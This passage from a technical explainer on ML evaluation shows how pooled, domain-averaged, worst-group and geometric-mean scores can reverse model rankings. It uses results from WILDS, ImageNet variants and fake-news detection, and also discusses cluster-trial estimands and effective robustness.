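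### Average and worst-case results on the same models

For several tasks, WILDS reports both a plain average and a score that emphasises rare or weak groups. The results below are from 2021, and later models do much better. The last column gives results for ordinary training with equal weight for each class.

| | ERM | CORAL | Group DRO | Equal class weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments: accuracy | **92.2** | 88.7 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
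| Toxic comments: worst cell | 56.0 | 65.6 | **70.0** | 69.2 |
| Wildlife: accuracy | 71.6 | **73.3** | 72.7 | 68.8 |
| Wildlife: macro F1 | 31.0 | **32.8** | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Land use: accuracy | **53.0** | 50.5 | 52.1 | – |
| Land use: worst region | **32.3** | 31.7 | 30.8 | – |
| Wealth: overall correlation | **0.78** | **0.78** | 0.75 | – |
| Wealth: lower of urban and rural | **0.45** | 0.44 | 0.39 | – |

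The ranking reverses most clearly on the toxic-comment data. ERM has the highest average accuracy of the four methods and by far the lowest accuracy in the worst cell. Equal class weights give almost the same result as Group DRO, which fits the arithmetic above. ERM's errors were concentrated in toxic comments, so giving that class more weight also helped the weak cells.

On the wildlife photographs, Group DRO's accuracy is 1.1 points higher than ERM's, but its macro F1 is 7.1 points lower. The accuracy difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, while the macro F1 difference is much larger than that variation. In the land-use results, CORAL moves from third place to second, but the differences in the worst region are too small to mean much. In the wealth results, the order of the models barely changes.

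Later methods tested on the same datasets show similar disagreements. *Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation* (Chi, Gu and colleagues, 2024) compares its method, VDPG, with several others, including FLYP and Meta-DMoE. FLYP trains the CLIP image model further on the labelled photographs, and Meta-DMoE adapts a smaller model to each new camera using a few unlabelled photographs.

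| | Meta-DMoE | FLYP | VDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife: accuracy | 77.2 | 72.2 | **78.8** |
| Wildlife: macro F1 | 34.0 | 41.9 | **46.5** |
| Land use: accuracy | 52.5 | **63.3** | 61.9 |
| Land use: worst region | 35.4 | 46.0 | **46.4** |

On the wildlife task, Meta-DMoE is 5 points more accurate than FLYP, but FLYP's macro F1 is almost 8 points higher. A team discarding empty photographs might reasonably prefer Meta-DMoE, whereas one monitoring rare animals would prefer FLYP. VDPG beats both models on both scores, so the choice of score does not change the winner on this task. It does change the winner on land use, although VDPG's lead of 0.4 points in the worst region is within the noise.

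*Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (Crasto and Rolf, 2025) gives a clearer example. It compares 17 methods on the land-use task, and most of them give the model each image's coordinates. ERM had the highest average accuracy, at 67.1 per cent, but the lowest accuracy in the worst region, at 47.6 per cent. The method with the highest worst-region accuracy reached 55.8 per cent there and averaged 66.6 per cent. It trains a separate classifier for each region and combines their predictions according to the image's location.

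The 17 methods differ by up to 2.4 points in average accuracy and up to 8.2 points in worst-region accuracy. The method with the best average accuracy scores 0.5 points higher overall than the method with the best worst-region accuracy, but 8.2 points lower in the worst region. Both differences are several times the standard errors.

Methods with better averages can also do worse in the weakest domain. On a species-recognition task with 14 biomes, such as desert and tundra, one version of the same approach raised average accuracy from ERM's 58.8 per cent to 65.2 but lowered accuracy in the worst biome from 53.1 to 47.0. On two of Crasto and Rolf's four datasets, however, the same method came first on both scores. One of these was a set of American photographs whose urban and rural domains were more similar in size, and there the two scores ranked the methods in nearly the same order.

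### Fake news on nine topics

*Where Detectors Fail* reports almost the same accuracy on Weibo21 for DAMMFND (91.58 per cent) and EGMD, the detector it introduces (91.63 per cent), but other scores separate them more. Weibo21 has 2,615 posts about society and only 236 about science. Averaging the nine published topic accuracies with equal weight gives 91.7 per cent for DAMMFND and 92.5 per cent for EGMD, a gap of 0.8 points. On the worst topic, the gap is 2.7 points. EGMD is more accurate on six topics and DAMMFND on three, so average rank also favours EGMD.

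The 2.7-point figure deserves some caution. DAMMFND's published accuracy on military news, its worst topic, is 86.96 per cent. On the same topic, EGMD scores 94.74 per cent and a third detector 97.37 per cent, which correspond to 36 and 37 correct answers out of 38. DAMMFND's accuracy doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 38, or any average over five runs on the same 38 posts. It may therefore come from different test posts, although the paper describes the settings as identical for all detectors. With only 38 posts, a single answer also changes accuracy by 2.6 points.

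On an older dataset, Weibo, the choice of score changes the order of two other detectors.

| | FSRU | MiMOE-FND |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | **92.65** | 90.45 |
| Domain-averaged accuracy | 87.4 | **90.9** |
| Worst-domain accuracy | 74.44 | **87.72** |

FSRU ranks second of eight detectors on overall accuracy but sixth on worst-domain accuracy. It is most accurate on posts about society, at 95.88 per cent, and least accurate on posts about disasters. EGMD ranks first on both scores, so the choice of score again changes the order of the other detectors but not the winner.

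The researchers also built a version of Weibo21 with topics of nearly equal size, the largest having 1.27 times as many posts as the smallest. On this version, a measure of how much error rates differ between topics fell 38 per cent for EGMD but hardly changed for DAMMFND. Equal sizes therefore don't guarantee that a model performs equally well on every topic.

### How one difficult dataset can decide a geometric mean

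The geometric mean can give a small domain more influence than its users might expect. In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) tested 12 image models on five variants of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They combined the results separately with a mean weighted by the number of images and with a geometric mean.

The same five models take the last five places under both measures, so Ozbulak and colleagues are right about the weaker models when they say the two measures "convey a similar message". Among the top seven, however, the rank correlation between the two orders is negative, at about −0.36. MoCo falls from first to second, and OBoW rises from seventh to first.

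| Variant | Images | MoCo | OBoW | MoCo divided by OBoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReaL (original photographs, corrected labels) | 50,000 | **81.3** | 79.4 | 1.02 |
| v2 (newly collected photographs) | 10,000 | **61.1** | 59.8 | 1.02 |
| Rendition (other visual styles) | 30,000 | **24.4** | 18.9 | 1.29 |
| Sketch | 50,889 | **26.1** | 19.7 | 1.32 |
| Adversarial (photographs that mislead classifiers) | 7,500 | 1.8 | **3.3** | 0.55 |
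| Size-weighted mean | | **45.6** | 41.6 | |
| Plain mean over variants | | **38.9** | 36.2 | |
| Geometric mean | | 22.4 | **22.5** | |

MoCo wins on four of the five variants, by as much as 6.4 points. OBoW leads on the Adversarial set by only 1.5 points, or about 110 images, but its accuracy there is nearly double MoCo's, and this ratio outweighs all of MoCo's leads combined. On these figures, about four more correct answers on that set would have put MoCo first.

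OBoW comes first on the geometric mean only because that score rewards proportional gains. Equal weighting doesn't explain the reversal, since the plain mean also gives all five variants the same weight but puts MoCo first and OBoW seventh. MoCo has the best average rank too. Without the Adversarial set, OBoW would be seventh even on the geometric mean. A geometric mean makes sense if going from 1.8 to 3.3 per cent is as valuable as going from 44 to 80, but an image classifier with either 1.8 or 3.3 per cent accuracy is too inaccurate for most uses.

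### When does the choice matter?

A model that is more accurate than another in every domain also wins on pooled accuracy, the domain average, the worst domain, any percentile, the geometric mean and average rank. Teams can therefore compare per-domain accuracies first and consider which score to use only if each model leads in some domains. Class-averaged accuracy and macro F1 can still favor the other model, because a model can gain accuracy in every domain by answering "empty" more often while missing more of the rare animals.

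When the leads do differ in direction, the choice matters most among models with similar averages, because a small difference in the average can then hide a large one elsewhere. Crasto and Rolf plot average against worst-group performance, which makes it easy to discard any model that another beats on both. On the land-use task, this leaves three of the 17 methods:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-region accuracy |
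|---|---|---|
| ERM | **67.1** | 47.6 |
| Regional classifiers with a simple encoding of location | 66.9 | 53.1 |
| Regional classifiers with a pretrained encoding of location | 66.6 | **55.8** |

The second method's average accuracy is 0.2 points lower than the first's, but its accuracy in the worst region is 5.5 points higher. The third method lowers the average by another 0.3 points and raises the worst region by another 2.7. A team could reasonably choose any of the three, depending on how much it cares about the worst region, but it would need both columns to see the tradeoff.

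## When is equal weight per domain the wrong choice?

The right weights depend on what people want the score to predict. Pooled accuracy suits a health service that will use the model only at the four tested hospitals and expects the same mix of images as in the test. Model X is very slightly ahead of Y on that score. If the service will install the model at an untested hospital, and the four hospitals are a fair sample of such hospitals, the domain average is the right score, and Y is much better on it.

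A health service that knows its future mix needs neither score. It can use the expected shares $p_d$ as weights:

$$A_p = \sum_d p_d\,a_d$$

If the four hospitals supplied 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the images, X would score 70.8 and Y 77.6. If the three smaller hospitals split the rest equally, X is the better choice only when hospital A supplies more than 79 per cent of the images.

The sizes of the domains in a test set often reflect who had data to contribute, so they may be a poor guide to future shares. Some language researchers therefore take their weights from outside the test set. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) weights each language by its number of speakers raised to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 counts every speaker equally, and a power of 0 counts every language equally.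 The power chosen changes which languages developers should improve first: Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish at 1, languages such as Amharic and Yoruba at intermediate powers, and languages of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri, near 0.

*Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) weights each language by its number of speakers (a power of 1) to measure the benefit to all speakers. *GlobalBench* (2023), a leaderboard for language technology, reports scores with both this weighting and equal weight per language (a power of 0).

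When most domains have no test data, a score with equal weight per domain can mostly measure how many domains have been tested. Blasi and colleagues count about 6,500 languages, but the question-answering benchmarks they examined covered at most 17. With equal weight per language, a system that answered perfectly in all 17 would score less than 0.3 per cent, because the untested languages count as zero.

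### The same choice in medical trials

Statisticians have studied this problem in *cluster-randomised trials*, which assign whole groups of people, such as hospitals or schools, to a treatment. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two *estimands*, meaning precise descriptions of the quantity a trial should estimate. The participant-average effect gives each person equal weight, like pooled accuracy. The cluster-average effect gives each group equal weight, like domain-averaged accuracy.

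Kahan and colleagues describe an invented trial in which a treatment has an effect of 5 in three clusters of 10 people and 1 in three clusters of 100. The participant-average effect is 1.4 and the cluster-average effect is 3. For a hospital programme meant to reduce deaths, they recommend the participant average, because it measures the effect on the whole population of patients. For a programme meant to stop doctors prescribing unnecessary antibiotics, the cluster average may also be of interest, because each doctor is a cluster and the programme aims to change doctors' habits.

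The two effects can differ when cluster size is *informative*, meaning that outcomes or the treatment effect vary with cluster size. In the hospital example, both models do better at the largest hospital, which corresponds to a difference in outcomes. X also leads only there, which corresponds to a difference in the treatment effect. If researchers measure the effect as a difference in means, the two effects differ only when the treatment effect varies with cluster size. The same condition applied to rankings earlier, with X's lead in place of the treatment effect.

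Informative size can also be an artefact. Clusters that treat patients well may also be better at recruiting them. Similarly, a hospital with an efficient imaging department might supply more and clearer images.

Mixed-effects models, a common method for grouped data, target neither estimand. They weight each cluster by its size and by how similar outcomes are within clusters. With a within-cluster correlation of 0.05, a cluster of 100 people gets about 2.4 times the weight of a cluster of 10. The estimate in the invented trial would then be about 2.2, and collecting more data would not move it to 1.4 or 3. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) proposes mixed models for evaluating language models, so an analyst who adds a term for each domain should check which average the mixed model estimates.

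The choice can change a trial's conclusion. Kahan, Blette and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, reanalysed a published trial and obtained odds ratios from 1.38 (p = 0.17) to 1.83 (p = 0.03), depending on the estimand. The weights don't explain all of that range, because the estimands also differed in whether the researchers compared outcomes overall or within each cluster.

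### How much noise do equal weights add?

Even when the domain average is the right target, a small test set may estimate it badly. For any fixed weights $p_d$, and with independent test examples, the sampling variance of the score is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(A_p) = \sum_d p_d^2\,\frac{a_d(1-a_d)}{n_d}$$

Setting $p_d = n_d/N$ gives the variance of pooled accuracy, and setting $p_d = 1/D$ gives that of the domain average. The square root of the variance is the standard error, which for model Y is about 1.1 points for the pooled score and 2.6 points for the domain average. The images that account for the error also differ between the two scores.

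| | Test images | Share of the variance, pooled | Share of the variance, domain-averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain A | 800 | **67%** | 1% |
| Domain B | 100 | 16% | 18% |
| Domain C | 60 | 10% | 32% |
| Domain D | 40 | 7% | **49%** |

Half of the uncertainty in the domain average comes from the 40 images at hospital D. Another 40 images from D would reduce the standard error from 2.6 to 2.3 points, whereas another 800 from A would leave it at 2.6.

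The domain average is noisier than the pooled score, but it can still separate two models more clearly. If the errors of X and Y were independent, X's pooled lead of 0.38 points would have a standard error of 1.5, so it could easily be chance. Y's domain-averaged lead of 10.25 points would have a standard error of 3.9. Both models classify the same images, so their scores usually rise and fall together, which makes these standard errors smaller. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton calculate in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) that a correlation of 0.5 between two equally noisy scores reduces the standard error of their difference by about 30 per cent, compared with independent scores.

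Equal weights make the estimate needlessly noisy when one model's lead is about the same everywhere. If Y were three points better than X at every hospital, the expected lead would be three points on both the pooled and equal-weight scores, but pooling would give well under half the standard error.

One remedy is a *hierarchical model*, which steadies the estimate for a small domain by pulling it towards what the analyst expects or towards the results from other domains. Longjohn and colleagues illustrate this with three invented tasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Models A and B both have a true accuracy of 50 per cent on every task, except that B's is 52.5 per cent on the smallest. They tie on the two large tasks, and on the small one B answers 115 questions correctly and A answers 100. The researchers first *bootstrap* the results, drawing new test sets at random from the existing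 questions, with repeats allowed, to see how much the scores vary. This gives a 95 per cent interval for the difference in domain-averaged accuracy that runs from 5.9 points in B's favour to 1.0 in A's. Their hierarchical model gives an interval of 0.3 to 2.1 points in B's favour, and they conclude that it correctly identifies the better model.

But much of that answer came from the analysis's starting assumptions. The hierarchical model started from an expected accuracy of 50 per cent for A and 52.5 per cent for B, and these expectations carried as much weight as 4,000 extra questions per task. If it had started from 50 per cent for both, B's estimated lead would have been only about 0.1 points and the interval would have included zero. Hierarchical models are useful for tiny domains, but readers need to know their starting assumptions.

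### More images or more domains?

The standard errors so far treat the four hospitals as the only ones of interest, which Kahan and colleagues (2024) call the finite-population perspective. In their super-population perspective, the clusters (here, the hospitals) are a random sample from a much larger population, and another sample would have given a different average. NIST, the American standards agency that published the report by Keller and colleagues, similarly separates benchmark accuracy, on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, on a wider population of similar questions.

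Let $\sigma_B^2$ be the variance of a model's true accuracy between hospitals in the wider population. If accuracy is unrelated to size, both scores estimate the mean over that population, and their variances are

$$\operatorname{Var}(A_{\text{domain}}) = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{D} + \frac{1}{D^2}\sum_d\frac{a_d(1-a_d)}{n_d}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(A_{\text{pooled}}) = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{D_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_d w_d\,a_d(1-a_d)$$

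Adding images reduces only the right-hand terms. The left-hand term shrinks as the number of domains grows, or as the effective number of domains grows if the score is pooled.

Model Y's accuracies at the four hospitals have a standard deviation of 9.1 points. After subtracting the part expected from sampling error, $\sigma_B$ is about 7.5 points. The standard error of the domain average as an estimate for new hospitals is therefore 4.6 points, which would fall only to 3.7 points with unlimited images from the same four hospitals. With so few hospitals, a conventional 95 per cent interval runs from about 60 to 89 per cent.

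The pooled score does worse at this task, with a standard error of 6.2 points, because its effective number of domains is only 1.5. Its apparent precision of 1.1 points applies only to the tested hospitals in their tested proportions. But if true accuracies varied between hospitals by less than about four points, the pooled score would be more precise even for new hospitals, because equal weights would mainly add noise from B, C and D.

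Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply the same reasoning to benchmarks for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using software tools. They define the reliability of a ranking as the variance due to lasting differences between models, divided by that variance plus the noise. For a fixed number of *scaffolds*, the programs that connect a model to its tools, the noise has the form

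$$V_{\text{scaffold}} + \frac{V_{\text{benchmark}}}{n_b} + \frac{V_{\text{task}}}{N}$$

where $n_b$ is the number of benchmarks, all of equal size, and $N$ is the total number of tasks. Each $V$ measures how much the models' relative performance depends on that factor. Spreading the same $N$ tasks over more benchmarks reduces the middle term and leaves the others alone, so it improves reliability whenever some models do relatively better on some benchmarks.

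On data from nine benchmarks, a test drawn from one benchmark had a projected reliability of about 0.44, while a test of the same total size drawn from all nine had a projected reliability of 0.75. The nine-benchmark figure would have been about 0.88 if benchmark differences had been the only source of noise. Even adding unlimited tasks to a single benchmark would have raised the reliability of its model ranking by at most about 0.10, because researchers had run each benchmark with only two or three scaffolds. The calculation assumes that extra benchmarks are as informative as the existing ones, so it doesn't justify adding datasets indiscriminately.

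### The definition of a domain sets the weights

The wheat data show how much the domain average can depend on the way images are grouped into domains. The 2020 test images came from four sources, which David and colleagues later divided into ten field sessions.

| Source in 2020 | Images | Weight in pooled score | Weight with four equal sources | Weight with ten equal sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
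| utokyo_1 (two sessions) | 994 | **78%** | 25% | 20% |
| UQ_1 (six sessions) | 142 | 11% | 25% | **60%** |
| utokyo_2 (one session) | 120 | 9% | 25% | 10% |
| NAU_1 (one session) | 20 | 2% | 25% | 10% |

With equal weight per session, the Australian source UQ_1 dominates the score almost as strongly as utokyo_1 dominated the pooled score. The effective number of sources is about 2.4, compared with 4 when each source has equal weight.

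David and colleagues split UQ_1 into six domains, one per session, to separate stages of ripening. But all six sessions came from a tractor at Gatton in Queensland between August and October 2015, so they are less independent than six farms would be. They kept the Hokkaido source utokyo_2 as one domain even though it combines photographs from many farmers' fields over several years. Equal weight per domain therefore gives the Gatton site six times the weight of all the utokyo_2 fields combined.

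Equal weight per session also lets a few unusual images strongly affect the score. In session UQ_2 (16 images, 39 wheat heads), one false box on an image without heads lowers the session's accuracy by 6.25 points and the ten-session average by 0.6 points. The drop in the average is three times the gap between the top two entries in the 2020 competition. In session UQ_5, where a typical image contains about 120 heads, one false box has less than a two-hundredth of that effect. David and colleagues warn in their 2023 account that the many empty images in UQ_1 and UQ_2 artificially lower accuracy.

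A compromise is to average the sessions within each source and then average the sources. UQ_1 would have a quarter of the weight, and each of its sessions about 4 per cent. Researchers still have to decide what counts as a source, but splitting one site further no longer increases its weight.

How domains are defined can also decide which model ranks higher. Suppose hospital A's 800 images came from 12 sessions of about 67 images each, with the same accuracies in every session. Counting each session as a domain would put X ahead of Y on the domain average, although neither model's predictions had changed. The sessions would be no smaller than the full sets of images from hospitals C and D, so this definition would not look unreasonable. Organisers should define their domains before they see any results.

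### What to do with tiny domains

Some researchers exclude domains below a minimum size. When Jiang and colleagues tested LADDER on wildlife photographs, they averaged accuracy over only the 35 camera locations with at least 50 images. If the images are independent, this rule limits the standard error to about 7 points for each location and about 1.2 points for the average. They describe worst-location accuracy as nearly degenerate with or without the filter.

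A minimum domain size also changes what the score measures, because it excludes small domains. A minimum of 50 examples would remove hospital D, where both models do worst, and raise X's domain average from 64.3 to 69.0 and Y's from 74.5 to 76.7. Y's standard error would fall only from 2.6 to 2.5 points, because the average would cover just three hospitals. Of the ten wheat sessions, the same minimum would remove all those from Australia and China, leaving only sessions from Japan. The right minimum depends on how much information each example contains, and a photograph with 100 labelled wheat heads contains more than a photograph of a single animal.

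Tiny groups cause more trouble when developers use them to choose a model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares methods for stopping image classifiers from relying on misleading features, such as a watermark that usually accompanies one class. The study divides images into four groups by class and misleading feature. In eight of its nine datasets, the validation set has 200 images, and each of the smallest groups has only two. Accuracy on a two-image group can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, so one image can change the average accuracy across the four groups by 12.5 points.

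Delzer and Bender selected models by an average that weights each group equally, and it sometimes led to the wrong choice. One method they tested removes the misleading feature from the network's internal activations at a chosen layer. For recognising blond hair in a version of CelebA with very few blond men, the validation score was highest when the method was applied at layer 1, but accuracy on the large test set was highest at layer 6. On simple synthetic images of coloured squares, validation correctly favoured layer 1. Two validation examples can represent squares that differ only in brightness much better than they can represent blond men. Group labels from an automatic tool made the validation score less reliable, and for one method on microscope images of ovarian follicles, the score became almost useless for choosing between settings.

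Trying many settings makes it likely that the one chosen scored well by luck. A model that is right half the time on two minority groups has a one-in-sixteen chance of classifying all four of their validation images correctly. Among 20 such models with independent errors, there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one does so.

It would be wrong to conclude that pooled validation accuracy is safer. The study also reports results for the original classifiers, before any correction.

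| Per cent | Pooled accuracy, validation | Group average, validation | Group average, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 97.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Smiling faces, two rare groups | 94.0 | 48.0 | 51.3 |
| Blond hair, one rare group | 89.0 | 79.2 | 76.2 |
| Lymph-node tissue, two rare groups | 99.0 | 75.0 | 55.3 |

Averaged over all nine datasets, the validation group average differs from the test group average by 4.5 points, while pooled validation accuracy differs from the test group average by 26 points. The group average is least accurate in the lymph-node result, where the classifier was evidently right on both validation images from one rare group and wrong on both from the other. Delzer and Bender did not use the group average to select these classifiers, so the comparison leaves out the extra optimism that selection adds. Even so, a team that cares about every group would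 do better to collect more examples from the rare ones than to return to pooled accuracy.

### A check on the ranking

When nobody can say exactly which weights are right, a team can find out whether the choice affects its ranking. The formula for power-law sampling also works for scores:

$$A(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_d n_d^{\alpha}\,a_d}{\sum_d n_d^{\alpha}}$$

An $\alpha$ of 1 gives pooled accuracy and an $\alpha$ of 0 gives the domain average. Lowering $\alpha$ gradually from 1 to 0 shows the value at which two models switch ranks. Blasi and colleagues made the same calculation for languages, using the number of speakers instead of the number of test examples.

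| $\alpha$ | Hospital A's weight | X's lead over Y, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | **0.38** |
| 0.95 | 78% | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 76% | −0.39 |
| 0.5 | 54% | −4.52 |
| 0 | 25% | −10.25 |

X loses its lead near $\alpha = 0.95$, when hospital A's weight has fallen by only two points. Calling X the winner therefore depends on weighting the domains in almost exactly their test-set proportions. Among models J, K, L and M from the previous comparison, J leads until $\alpha$ falls to about 0.83, and K leads from there to 0.

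If the domains differ in size and are listed from largest to smallest, two models can swap ranks at most as many times as the lead switches between them along the list. X leads on A and trails on B, C and D, so the two models swap only once.

The check covers only weights that depend on size. Neither L nor M ranks first at any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, although L has the best geometric mean and M has the best worst-domain accuracy. A service that expects most of its images to come from hospital D should use D's expected share in the formula for $A_p$.

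Bootstrapping whole domains shows how much the result depends on which domains happened to be in the test, which changing the weights doesn't show. The analyst draws as many domains as the test set contains, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the ranking each time. With four hospitals, there are 256 equally likely draws. On the domain average, Y wins 251, X wins one, and four are ties. On pooled accuracy, X wins 159 and Y wins 97, including all 81 draws that leave out hospital A.

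Also drawing images within each selected hospital would add the sampling error. If several domains come from one site, as the six sessions of UQ_1 do, the analyst should draw sites instead of sessions. The bootstrap is still crude with only four domains, and Kahan and colleagues (2022) warn that common analyses of individual-level data also understate uncertainty when there are few clusters.

Outsiders can do all of these calculations if the team publishes a table showing, for every domain, the number of examples and the number each model got right. They can then apply their own weights, merge domains or drop the smallest. To estimate the uncertainty of a difference between two models, they also need the number of examples in each domain that only one of the two got right. Where rare classes matter, the table should give the counts for each class within each domain.

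## What do these scores say about robustness to distribution shift?

A model is robust to a distribution shift if it works about as well on the new data as on the kind of data it learned from. The simplest measure is the drop from in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy. Suppose models X and Y saw only images from hospital A during training. X's accuracy falls from 92 per cent on new images from A to an average of 55 per cent at the other three hospitals, while Y's falls from 88 to 70. X loses 37 points and Y loses 18, yet their pooled accuracies over all four hospitals are almost equal, at 84.9 and 84.5.

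The domain average, which ranks Y first, doesn't measure robustness either. A model with 74.5 per cent accuracy at every hospital would have the same domain average as Y and no drop in accuracy. Measuring a drop requires separate scores for training and unseen domains, as in the earlier comparison of prompt classifiers on familiar and left-out datasets.

Each of those two scores is an average, so both depend on the domain weights. Suppose X and Y had trained on hospitals A and B, leaving C and D unseen, and had the same accuracies as before.

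| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals, pooled | 88.4 | 86.2 |
| Unseen hospitals, pooled | 53.0 | 69.2 |
| **Drop, pooled** | **35.4** | **17.0** |
| Training hospitals, equal weights | 76.0 | 80.0 |
| Unseen hospitals, equal weights | 52.5 | 69.0 |
| **Drop, equal weights** | **23.5** | **11.0** |

Weighting the hospitals equally cuts X's drop in accuracy by a third, although its predictions are the same. X is only 60 per cent accurate at hospital B, where it trained, so much of its error comes from a weakness at small hospitals in general. The pooled score for the training hospitals obscures this weakness, so a reader who looks only at the pooled drop would attribute all of it to the move to new hospitals.

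### Is the new data simply harder?

Scores can also drop because the new examples are harder for any model. In an example from Koh and colleagues, wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are difficult for detectors to separate. Even a detector trained in those regions would score lower there. To isolate the effect of the shift, they recommend keeping the test data fixed and changing the training data. They describe five ways to obtain the in-distribution figure.

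| Comparison | In-distribution figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Train and test on the new domains | Needs a full-sized training set from the new domains |
| Mixed-to-test | Train on old and new domains, test on the new ones | The model has to fit both, which may lower the figure |
| Train-to-train | Train and test on the old domains | The old domains may be easier |
| Random split | Shuffle all the data, then train and test | The test examples differ from the out-of-distribution ones |
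| Average | The model's average score, to set against its score on the weakest groups | Compares two ways of scoring |

No WILDS dataset has enough data for the test-to-test comparison, so the team used mixed-to-test where it could. The earlier wheat experiment, which added images from the test sessions to the training data, is a mixed-to-test comparison, and it shows a 13.7-point drop that harder photographs can't explain. For the tumour images, the team used the train-to-train comparison, in which accuracy fell from 93.2 to 70.3 per cent. Some of that 22.9-point drop could in principle come from the test hospital's images being harder. A mixed-to-test comparison could also be applied to X. If adding images from B, C and D to its training data raised its average on those three from 55 to 80 per cent, about 25 of its 37 lost points would be due to the shift.

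For toxic comments, ERM's accuracy in the worst cell is 36.2 points below its average accuracy on the same test set, the largest gap that Koh and colleagues list. This is a serious weakness, but the model had seen comments about every identity during training, and the gap depends on how the scores weight the comments.

Such gaps also include sampling noise. For product reviews, the gap between the average and the 10th percentile of reviewers is 18.1 points. With only 75 reviews per person, even a model equally accurate for everyone would show a gap of about 6.6 points by chance.

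### Effective robustness

Better models usually have higher accuracy on both old and new data, which makes it hard to tell robustness from general quality. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one model falls from 80 to 75 per cent and another from 90 to 76. The second model is slightly more accurate on the new data, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5.

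Their solution is to ask how accurate a model is on the new data compared with what its in-distribution accuracy would predict. They call the difference *effective robustness*:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set and $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one. Taori and colleagues obtain the baseline function $\beta$ by fitting a line to the results of many ordinary models after stretching both axes near 0 and 100 per cent. Suppose ordinary models with 88 per cent accuracy at hospital A average 62 per cent elsewhere, and those with 92 per cent average 67. Y's effective robustness would then be +8 points and X's would be −12.

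The researchers tested 204 image classifiers in 213 settings. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the line fitted the ordinary models almost perfectly. Most methods meant to make models robust left them on or near the line. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data, and their gains were small. A model trained on 11,000 image categories was 2.1 points above the line, whereas one trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below it.

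A model can also have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Taori and colleagues tested models trained to resist deliberately altered images on neighbouring video frames that people see as nearly identical. These models were on average 6.7 points above the line, but the ResNet-50 networks among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network without the special training. The networks had lost so much ordinary accuracy that they could exceed the low accuracy predicted by the line and still do worse than the original network. The researchers recommend also reporting *relative robustness*, the change in accuracy on the new data compared with the same model without the special training.

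The result also depends on which data counts as in-distribution. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of web photographs. It finds that conclusions about robustness contradict each other depending on which collection supplies the in-distribution test set, and proposes predicting out-of-distribution accuracy from accuracy on both test sets. Similarly, if a model is trained at several hospitals and hospital A supplies most of the in-distribution test images, the baseline mostly predicts accuracy elsewhere from accuracy at A.

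According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), changing the size of a training set without changing its composition affects accuracy but not effective robustness. If that holds for hospitals as well as for web photographs, collecting ten times as many images in the same proportions of 80, 10, 6 and 4 would make a model more accurate but wouldn't increase its effective robustness.

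### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness is only useful if ordinary models follow a clear trend. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models to find out how often this happens. They plotted each model's in-distribution accuracy against its out-of-distribution accuracy, using the *probit* scale on both axes. This scale converts an accuracy into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2. On many datasets, the points lay close to a straight line. The $R^2$ column gives the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that the line explains.

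| Training data | New data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | Newly collected photographs | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite land use | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

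In tests on CIFAR-10, satellite images and other data, changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line. If every shift behaved like this, a dominant domain would do little harm to a ranking, because the best model on that domain would also be the best elsewhere. But X and Y could not both lie on a rising line, because X is better than Y at hospital A and worse at the other hospitals.

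Miller and colleagues offer a mathematical model of how a line could arise. It has two classes of points, each forming a round cloud in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and also moves them in a random direction. For any linear classifier that doesn't depend on that direction,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1)$$

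where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit. With $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$, a classifier with 97.7 per cent accuracy falls to 91.9, and one with 84.1 per cent falls to 75.8. The order stays the same because the shift has nothing to do with what either classifier has learned. Real shifts often lack this property. A hospital's staining method may be exactly what a classifier has learned to rely on.

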